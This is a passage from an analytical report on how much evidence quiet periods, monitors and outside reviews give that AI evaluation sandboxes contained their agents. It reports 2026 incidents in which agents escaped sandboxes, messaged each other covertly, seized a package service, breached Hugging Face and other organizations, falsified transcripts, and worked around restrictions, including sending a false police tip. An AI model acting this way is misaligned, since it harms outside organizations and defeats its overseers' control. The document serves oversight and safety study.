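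The rate also depends heavily on which runs the developer counts. In Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts, the same seven runs amount to about 1.5 per 100 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, although no evaluation had become safer. Many of the added transcripts were probably much less likely to involve an attack. A leak rate should include only runs in which that kind of leak could have happened.

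### When one mistake affects many runs

The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent, and runs in a shared environment usually are not. All four Anthropic incidents stemmed from a single misunderstanding. If a configuration is closed, 500 runs in it without a detected leak provide hardly more evidence than one run does about whether the next configuration is closed.

Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If the runs come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the developer divides the number of runs by

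1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this correction to safety tests that use many variants of the same prompt. With 25 variants of each prompt and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the actual number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when the results within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation.

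Suppose that a developer has 10,000 quiet runs, 500 in each of 20 configurations, and would have noticed any leak.

| Correlation within a configuration | Effective number of runs | Limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 1,669 | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

The limit in the last row applies to the share of configurations that leak. The developer rarely knows the correlation between runs, which depends on the cause of the leak. An open connection affects every run in a configuration, so the number of configurations is the right count. Leaks that require a model to find an unusual trick may be closer to independent from run to run, unless the models can share the trick, as OpenAI's agents did.

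If the 1,286 runs in the September example used four configurations, the lack of detected leaks cannot by itself rule out that half of all such configurations have an open connection. The developer's connection tests are better evidence on this point, because one good test of each configuration checks all four directly. The developer needs the runs mainly as evidence about rarer routes that its tests did not try.

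Engineers have studied the same problem in control software, where failures often come in clusters. One error can corrupt a program's memory and cause more errors, or a self-driving car can make several mistakes in a row in bad weather. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated how much confidence a test record supports when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. In some cases, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. A system that works for a long stretch and then fails for a long stretch is also likely to have a perfect record early on, and a few isolated failures make that pattern less likely.

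### Quiet periods and newer models

So far the calculations have assumed that conditions stay the same. Even then, a quiet period supports only modest predictions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t₀* without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

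*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

After 30 days without a detected leak, the chance of another 30 is 50%, and the chance of another 90 is 25%. To claim a 50% chance of a decade without a detected leak, an observer must either watch for a decade first or have other evidence, such as a proof or a set of passed tests.

Littlewood and Strigini treated a series of products in a similar way. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer that has contained five models in a row would put the chance of containing the sixth at 6/7, or 86%. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way. With AI models, the difference can be large. In the UK institute's Zero Energy test, new models succeeded where an earlier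 one had always failed.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much of an old system's record a new one can inherit. Suppose that the old system is known to fail with probability *pₐ*, and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. With no other evidence about the new system, its expected chance of failure could be as high as

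1 − (1 − *pₐ*)*c*.

Suppose a sandbox has a 0.1% chance of a leak per run with the old model. If the developer is 90% confident that the new model is no more likely to cause a leak, the chance per run with the new model could still be as high as about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt about the new model, so a longer period without detected leaks from the old model would barely reduce it. The developer would learn more by testing whether the new model can escape.

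Improving the sandbox does not fully solve the problem either. Littlewood and colleagues found that even when an assessor is certain that a new system is more reliable than the old one, treating the old system's record as the new one's leads to overly optimistic predictions after further testing. One reason is that an improvement can turn a frequent failure into one too rare for testing to catch. If a repair to a sandbox reduces escapes from one run in ten to one in 2,000, a trial of 100 runs would almost certainly have revealed the old fault but has only about a 5% chance of revealing the remaining one.

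The detection probability can also change with the model. A monitor that finds 90% of the leaks planted in an old model's transcripts may find a smaller share when a new model explains its actions more persuasively. The developer should repeat the planted-leak test with the new model's transcripts before reusing the old figure.

### METR and the quiet weeks after Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's sabotage risk report assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work or act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March 3 version, agrees that this risk was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. METR (2026) made the same point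 in its review of the February draft.

METR made reasonable but limited use of the weeks without a major public incident, adding them to other evidence without putting a number on them. How much those weeks show depends on what a dangerous model would have done in that time. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would be reckless, with a 95% chance of causing a major public incident within weeks, the absence of one lowers the 2% to 0.1%. If it would be patient, with only a 20% chance of causing one in that time, the 2% falls only to 1.6%.

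Several of the dangers in Anthropic's report are forms of sabotage that might take place inside an AI company and have no visible effect for months. They include subtly poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code and tampering with the training data of later models. Weeks of public use are much better evidence about conspicuous harm to customers than about such sabotage.

METR also had reasons to think smaller problems were going unnoticed. It knew of some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. It was concerned that the model might recognize tests and behave differently in them, which would make a test that found no problems weak evidence about ordinary use. It also recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% to closer to 100%. If a monitor reads a random 10% of sessions, it has at most a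 10% chance of detecting an incident confined to one session. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance of such an incident should lower that estimate only to 4.5% if the monitor found nothing.

Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR replied that the changes in scale and training were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behavior to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. In its tests, METR had found five runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

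When METR wrote this, Anthropic had not yet discovered the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident does not contradict METR's statement, which was about major incidents in public use, not tests before release. But anyone who had applied the statement to the model's testing as well would have been wrong, and could not have discovered the error from what was known in March.

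## Cases in which quiet or steady indicators misled

The calculations so far assume that anyone who sees a sign of a leak recognizes it as one. OpenAI staff saw signs at least three times between May and early July 2026, but the evaluations continued. Anthropic had fewer signs, partly because the organizations that Claude had broken into had not noticed anything either.

### OpenAI's warning signs

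OpenAI's investigators later determined that agents first wrote a file to the package service on April 20. The signals staff could see at the time began about five weeks later.

| Date (UTC) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | It has described no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan inside the research environment | Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run could continue |
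| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity brought down the package service, and an alert followed | Responders found that agents had administrator control, and took the service offline |
| July 6 | A rebuilt service came online | Blocked the flaws it had found |
| July 7 | No outside access since the rebuild, as far as anyone knew | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet at 00:06 | It has reported no alert |
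| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 pointed to unusual calls to an identity system | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Credentials from the two investigations matched | Told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the May observation and the alert that led OpenAI to shut the evaluation down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, but OpenAI doesn't say whether weekend staffing affected its response.

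Outsiders can check very little of what happened before July 7. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Readers know what OpenAI's staff decided in May and June, but the company's report contains essentially none of their reasoning, according to a LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*.

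### An alert with a known cause

The responders may have seen no need to stop the run on June 27 because a hacking test can be expected to set off security alerts. But they had also found that the evaluation was passing messages through the package service. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so the responders' explanation described a leak. A scan is weak evidence of an escape during a hacking test, but messages between sealed sandboxes are much stronger evidence because runs that stayed within their boundaries could not have exchanged them. If a written claim had counted any message between runs as a leak, the responders could have compared their finding with it.

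The number of alerts may also matter. Anthropic describes a similar problem with its training environments in the spring of 2026. A person had to judge each environment that its automated review flagged, and problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company froze changes for about a month, reviewed the environments, and flagged more than 10% of those in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

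OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive. This rule would have helped on June 27 only if the responders had agreed on what a false positive was. The scan was real, but someone could have called the alert a false positive because hacking was the purpose of the test. A developer should let staff dismiss an alert only if they have shown that nothing crossed the boundary.

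### A fix followed by a quiet day

OpenAI has not explained why it resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The timing suggests that it treated fixing the known flaws as enough evidence that the barrier was closed.

The quiet period after the rebuild added almost nothing to that evidence. The cybersecurity evaluations were not running on July 6, so the agents most likely to look for a way out were absent. A quiet period after a repair should be counted from when the activity that caused the leak resumes. By that count, this one lasted about 24 hours at most, because agents were on the internet just after midnight on July 8.

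That afternoon, agents also began exchanging messages again, in a new form. A search of the rebuilt service for messages like the old ones would have found none. OpenAI does not say whether anyone ran such a search, but the case shows how a repair can make an indicator go quiet while the behavior it was meant to detect continues.

OpenAI also needed luck to discover the earlier takeover. Responders found it only while recovering from an outage that the agents' heavy traffic had caused. If the agents had sent less traffic, the service might have stayed up and the agents might have kept control for longer.

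### Signals that nobody combined

By July 5, people at OpenAI had collectively seen forbidden internet access, messages between agents and a takeover of the package service. Staff had noticed the message board in May and again on June 27. But when the company made its repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or how much the messages mattered.

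Signals that are weak separately can be strong together. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that agents are escaping at 1%, and three teams each see something five times as likely if agents are escaping as if they are not. One such signal raises that chance to about 5%. If each team acts only when the chance exceeds 20%, none of them will act. Someone who saw all three signals would multiply the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, and get a 56% chance.

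This calculation assumes that the signals are independent. Three alerts from one sensor about the same scan would provide little more information than one. The signals at OpenAI came from different sources (a team watching agents, a network tool and an outage), so together they are more informative than repeated alerts from one sensor would be.

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security data and found the intrusion by correlating several signals. Its July 16 disclosure described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and software that seemed to come from security research. A reader who knew that OpenAI's own agents had taken over a service two weeks earlier would have had a reason to check OpenAI's evaluations. That connection is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI inquired the day after the disclosure as a customer whose data might be at risk.

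A developer is more likely to connect related anomalies if it files each one under the system involved, regardless of which team noticed it. The signals of May 26, June 27, July 5 and July 19 all involved the package service. If they had been filed this way, anyone opening a new alert about the service would have seen the earlier ones.

### A steady total with a changing mix

After the incident, OpenAI searched agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model to see how often the agents had communicated without permission. The overall rate had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an expanded scale, which suggests that they remained a small part of the total.

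OpenAI also describes how such communication could develop. Agents first left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test something. Other agents found the notes, sometimes inferred that other agents were present, and realized they could collaborate there. A simple count of notes doesn't distinguish a reminder from a shared test answer.

Suppose a developer reviews 10,000 runs from each quarter of a training run and sorts every unauthorized entry in shared storage by type.

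| Quarter | Agent's notes to itself | Requests to other agents | Shared answers or credentials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 18 | 2 | 200 |
| Second | 176 | 20 | 5 | 201 |
| Third | 168 | 19 | 11 | 198 |
| Fourth | 157 | 20 | 24 | 201 |

The total hardly changes, while the most serious type becomes 12 times as common. Even if harmless notes had stayed at 180 instead of falling, the total would have been a poor indicator. It would have ended at 224, and a count that averages 200 typically varies by about 14 through chance alone, so 224 would not stand out much.

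Counting the serious cases separately would have given a warning by the third quarter. If the true average were still 2, a count of 11 or more would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 quarters. The developer could instead weight each type, for example at 1, 10 and 100 points. The score would then rise from 560 to 2,757, but people could dispute the weights, so separate alarms are simpler.

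To count serious cases separately, the developer has to decide beforehand which cases are serious. OpenAI did its analysis after the incident and acknowledges that hindsight made it better at finding this behavior. The trend is still informative if OpenAI searched the early and late parts of the run in the same way, but it does not show that OpenAI could have recognized the trend in June.

Two other indicators from the same investigation did rise. Agents' probing of infrastructure outside their tasks increased over one training run, and cheating increased over the runs that contributed to the incident.

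An average over many tasks can also hide that the risk is concentrated in some of them. No model had ever solved 198 of the cybersecurity evaluation's 898 tasks (22%) in OpenAI's internal tests, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. If a developer removed most of the impossible tasks, its leak rate would probably fall even if the sandbox were no more secure, and the rate would rise again when new ones were added. The developer should therefore report results for impossible tasks separately.

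Trouble-free use by customers can mislead for a similar reason. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. At that ratio, 100,000 quiet runs in the product would provide only about as much evidence about leaks in the research environment as 1,000 quiet runs there.

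### Silence from the affected organizations

A lack of complaints from outsiders can also falsely reassure a developer. When Anthropic tried to contact the three victim organizations in late July, neither of the two it could reach had noticed the intrusions. At one of the three, Claude had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Claude got in by using basic techniques against weaknesses such as poor passwords, which makes the victims' silence less surprising. Organizations with weak security are easier to break into and are probably also less likely to notice an intrusion.

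Suppose that a model attacks 100 well-defended organizations and 100 poorly defended ones. It gets into 5 of the well-defended organizations, and 4 of those notice. It gets into 50 of the poorly defended ones, and 5 of those notice. Averaging the two groups' detection rates, 80% and 10%, would suggest that an organization has a 45% chance of noticing an intrusion, but only 9 of the 55 actual victims, or 16%, notice.

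A victim that notices an intrusion still has to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days but said in its disclosure that it did not know which model was behind the attack. If half of the victims that notice can identify the developer and contact it, the developer will hear about only 8% of intrusions. If the developer initially put the probability of an intrusion at 5%, hearing nothing lowers that probability only to 4.6%.

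Automatic defenses can also stop an attack without the developer finding out. The public registry's security systems removed the malicious software package roughly an hour after Claude uploaded it. This limited the harm, but Anthropic learned of the upload only through its own review.

### Unintended actions on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, groups cases into four categories. Claude had submitted forms, run commands on a server, reached restricted data and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous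 sources, that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, which nobody processed.

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July is the best-documented case. According to the dates in the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company alerted the police on October 7 and met them the next day, which may be why some accounts date the alert to October 8.

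During those 72 days, Anthropic disclosed its first three intrusions, announced improvements to its monitoring and finished its wider search for serious incidents, but did not discover the tip.

Claude's instructions also left a gap. It was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and was barred from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, from The Pulse of NH, quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only for the more specific prohibitions would probably have reported no violation. It would have caught the tip only if someone had also set it to flag false statements to third parties.

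The police didn't know about the tip either. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam, and that the police found it in the records only after Anthropic told them. As with the software package, an automatic filter limited the harm but also made a complaint less likely.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. When a model stops at a restriction, the developer sees a failed task or a refusal. If the model gets around the restriction instead, the task may count as a success and refusals may fall, so ordinary indicators can improve. A developer should therefore check how the model succeeded in a sample of successful runs, especially on tasks that earlier models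 could not complete.

Search Engine Journal reports that in another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step but submitted forms several times, apparently by accident, because it expected another confirmation page. A monitor that looked for bad intentions in the model's reasoning would probably have found none, but a record of the requests sent to the website would have shown the submissions.

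Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Checking the measures first is sensible, because a lack of alerts from an untested monitor is weak evidence that a restriction has held.

### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

One could argue that the developers in these cases only needed better monitors. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems.

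Even if this is right, the page might have come too late to keep the agents in their sandbox. An agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production system at 04:38 on July 11, so "more than a day before" could mean as late as the early hours of July 10, two days after agents had reached the internet. The page could have come much earlier, but OpenAI gives no time. A monitor that protected Hugging Face would have been very valuable, but by the time of the page, a claim that nothing had left the sandbox could already have been false.

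Alerts also help only if staff act on them. Staff received alerts on June 27 and July 5, but the evaluations continued or soon resumed. On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents read the 956 stored secrets, took over a host machine and created an administrator account. They also solved the task the evaluation had set three minutes before the shutdown began.

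OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and gives them another 30 minutes to either establish that the alert is false or pause the activity. On that schedule, responders that day would have paused the runs by about 13:03, roughly 100 minutes before agents began reading the secrets at 14:43. The new rule for pausing is therefore at least as important to the case for OpenAI's reforms as the new monitor.

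Stronger models may also defeat defenses that would have worked in July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that, with current systems, labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay in their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

A developer's claim that its new monitor would have caught an old incident shows that the records contained enough information to reveal the leak. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the graders, so the records held plenty of evidence for a monitor to detect. If the new monitor had missed the incident even after its designers had studied it, a lack of alerts would not be trustworthy evidence that no new incident had occurred.

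A successful result is much weaker evidence, because the designers knew what to look for. Even in a blind test with only one incident, detecting it would be compatible with a detection probability as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic's claim about its new tools has the same limitation. UA.News, summarizing an Ars Technica report, says the tools blocked all the unwanted actions in Anthropic's October report when the company repeated the tests. That is good evidence that the tools block those actions, but weaker evidence that they would block unfamiliar ones.

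OpenAI's claim also omits the rate of false alarms, which matters because a monitor that paged someone about every run would have caught the incident too. If a developer carries out 100,000 runs a week and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff would get 1,000 false pages a week, or about one every ten minutes, and would soon start explaining them away. At 0.01%, they would get ten a week and could investigate each one.

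OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the high-risk outputs in the evaluation as unsafe, but it turns them off for such tests because it wants to measure hacking. Even if the safeguards can recognize hacking, that does not show that they can tell an attack on a permitted target from an attack on Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a separate reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. This result is more relevant, but readers would also need to know how many permitted actions the model flagged.

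OpenAI could test its claim more strictly by fixing the monitor's settings and running it on all the stored research runs from April to July, without labeling which ones were part of the incident. It could then publish the date the monitor first correctly paged staff and the number of false pages each week. If the first correct page came in May, OpenAI would have had about six weeks to act before the breach. OpenAI could also test whether the monitor detects leaks its designers have not studied by running it on another company's incidents, such as those in Anthropic's transcripts, before OpenAI's staff have read them.

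## Letting outsiders check the claim

A developer can test its barrier, protect its logs and measure its search and still not convince anyone outside the company. Regulators, partners and affected organizations did not watch the tests, and most will never see a transcript. They need a document they can check, and some need access to the records behind it.

### The assurance case

An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system has a particular property, such as being safe enough to use. It sets out the claim, the reasoning, the evidence for each step and the assumptions the reasoning depends on. Railway and nuclear engineers have long written such cases, and AI developers have begun to write similar documents. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.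 The report excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions are central, so an employee's theft of model weights would not contradict its claim. METR reviewed the report and found the evidence clear and reasonably complete.

In the September example, the developer could claim that none of the 1,286 listed runs in its 30-day evaluation exchanged data with any unpermitted system. It could argue both that the barrier was closed and that somebody would have noticed a leak.

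| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer listed every path out | Settings read from the running machines; a trial in which the tested model looked for a way out | A flaw in the package mirror that neither the staff nor the model found |
| Every path was closed | A refused test connection before each run | An opening that appeared after the test; a more capable model than the one in the trial |
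| A leak would have left a record | Firewall, lookup and storage logs with no missing heartbeats; 97 of 100 sampled downloads found in the transcripts | A model that altered the logs or falsified its results |
| The search would have found that record | 36 of 50 planted leaks found | Real leaks that are harder to recognize than the planted ones |
| The search found no leak | The search results, with a reason for every dismissed flag | A reviewer who dismissed a real leak as a false alarm |

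An outsider should probably start with the right-hand column, because it shows where the developer could be wrong, and then look for an assumption that appears in both arguments. If each argument has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and the assumptions are unrelated, the chance that both arguments fail is 1%. But if both rely on the same list of paths, and there is a 5% chance that the list lacks the path that matters, the chance that both fail is at least 5%, and collecting more logs of the listed paths would not lower that minimum.

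Writing a case can also expose a step that lacks evidence. In a case for the Irregular evaluations, Anthropic would have had to cite its own prompt as evidence that the connection was closed, and anyone who read that could have asked Irregular whether it really was.

Outsiders can test some steps themselves. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR had also found several in a similar test of Anthropic's systems, published in March. Developers who plant leaks in their own records may not think of such weaknesses.

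Giving a reviewer access adds an entry to the developer's list of paths and permitted users. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### The terms of two investigations

Outside reviewers can check only what their agreement with the developer lets them see. METR agreed to investigate both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents, on different terms.

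| Term | OpenAI incident | Anthropic incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the incident window |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions | All four incidents |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
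| Main model | No access | Access under discussion in July |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Not covered in the September announcement |

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research carried out the OpenAI investigation. They examined seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

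These questions do not cover what else leaked. The agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, and whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. METR's report is therefore not evidence that there were no other victims. It also does not confirm OpenAI's account, because METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

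The dates also depended on OpenAI's account. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day. Checking whether this was the first time was out of scope, and nearly all the transcripts METR read were from July 7 or later.

METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented a useful experiment in which investigators restart a model partway through a transcript, change the evidence given to it and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic used this method on its own incidents, and the results helped change its explanation of them. A developer that deactivates a model after an incident could keep a copy running in a stronger sandbox for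 investigators.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announced the agreement with METR on September 9. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it considered necessary. In July, Anthropic had said the talks covered access to all transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models. In the September announcement, Anthropic mentioned transcripts and staff but did not say whether METR can run the models.

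Eight weeks from the announcement was early November, but METR appears not to have published its findings by December 5. Its home page that day featured the OpenAI investigation and an assessment of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but no report on the four incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the assessment, published on November 5, is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

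### Whether the reviews are independent

Critics object that a company-approved review is not independent, however honest the reviewers are. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. It cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other critics point out that a company can refuse to invite reviewers back, which gives reviewers a reason to be lenient even if the company never redacts their work.

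METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use to analyze the transcripts. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and argue that voluntary access is worth protecting, since companies could otherwise keep such incidents to themselves. They also say that OpenAI was forthcoming.

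The record partly supports them. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and it supplied a much larger set of transcripts after METR questioned the completeness of the first. It also raised METR's limit for processing text with OpenAI's model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The published report includes findings that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed, such as the falsified transcripts. But METR's admission also confirms part of the criticism. Concern about companies' reactions did influence how the investigators wrote, though readers can't tell how much.

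A company's right to block publication matters most when a review finds nothing wrong. Suppose reviewers would find 70% of leaks, and a company with a veto would suppress half of the unfavorable reports. The public would then hear about only 35% of leaks. Announcing the review in advance helps, because people will notice if no report appears. Anthropic has done this for the four incidents.

Anthropic's publication terms have since become less restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*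 (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

Under an arrangement announced in October, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. NDTV reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. METR has no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The last exclusion could limit what METR sees after an incident, when a company's lawyers often direct the investigation.

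Redactions also affect readers who trust the reviewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions to the November research assessment make it "harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others move faster. A developer reporting on a sandbox may have an equally good reason to redact, such as a flaw it has not yet repaired. It can show the reviewer the full description and let the reviewer say publicly whether the conclusion depends on the redacted parts.

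### Dating and revising the first statement

A developer usually has to make its first statement before anyone has finished investigating. On July 30, six days after finding its first three incidents, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models, given their prompts, to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

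On September 9 Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

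The July statement also said that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, stopped when it realized its target was real. Anthropic considered this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it wanted more tests. When Anthropic later restarted that model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so the original decision to stop may have been chance.

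Neither revision changes whether the barrier held, because the connection was open under both explanations, but they affect what a developer should do next. Closing the connection would largely solve a purely operational failure, but if the models are also reckless, the next barrier has to withstand their attempts to get around it. In a simulated exercise modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

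Waiting until September to disclose anything would have been worse, since other laboratories needed to know to check their own tests. Anthropic had also warned that its July post reflected its current understanding and would be updated if details changed. The post ends with a correction dated August 3, which fixed the name of an evaluation. A developer should likewise mark a change of explanation with a date and a link at the top of the old statement, so that someone who finds only the first version knows it is out of date.

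Separating observations from explanations also helps. The statement "Six runs reached outside systems" came from the transcripts, and the developer can add a seventh run later without rewriting the rest. The statement "The models believed they were in a simulation" was an inference from the models' words, and Anthropic could have labeled it as one.

### What authorities can demand

METR investigated by invitation, but some authorities can demand records from an unwilling company. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has questioned Anthropic and OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported that it plans to formally investigate both. The Next Web reported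 in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, the Commission may have less power over a test sandbox than over the finished product.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so a company's public statements about its safeguards could become evidence. A developer that announces a sandbox held when its own logs show a leak may face more legal trouble for the announcement than for the leak.

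Other authorities have asked for less. A group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, and a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The instruction to preserve records may be more useful than the briefing, because companies routinely delete old logs and a later subpoena cannot recover them. Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incident on September 30.

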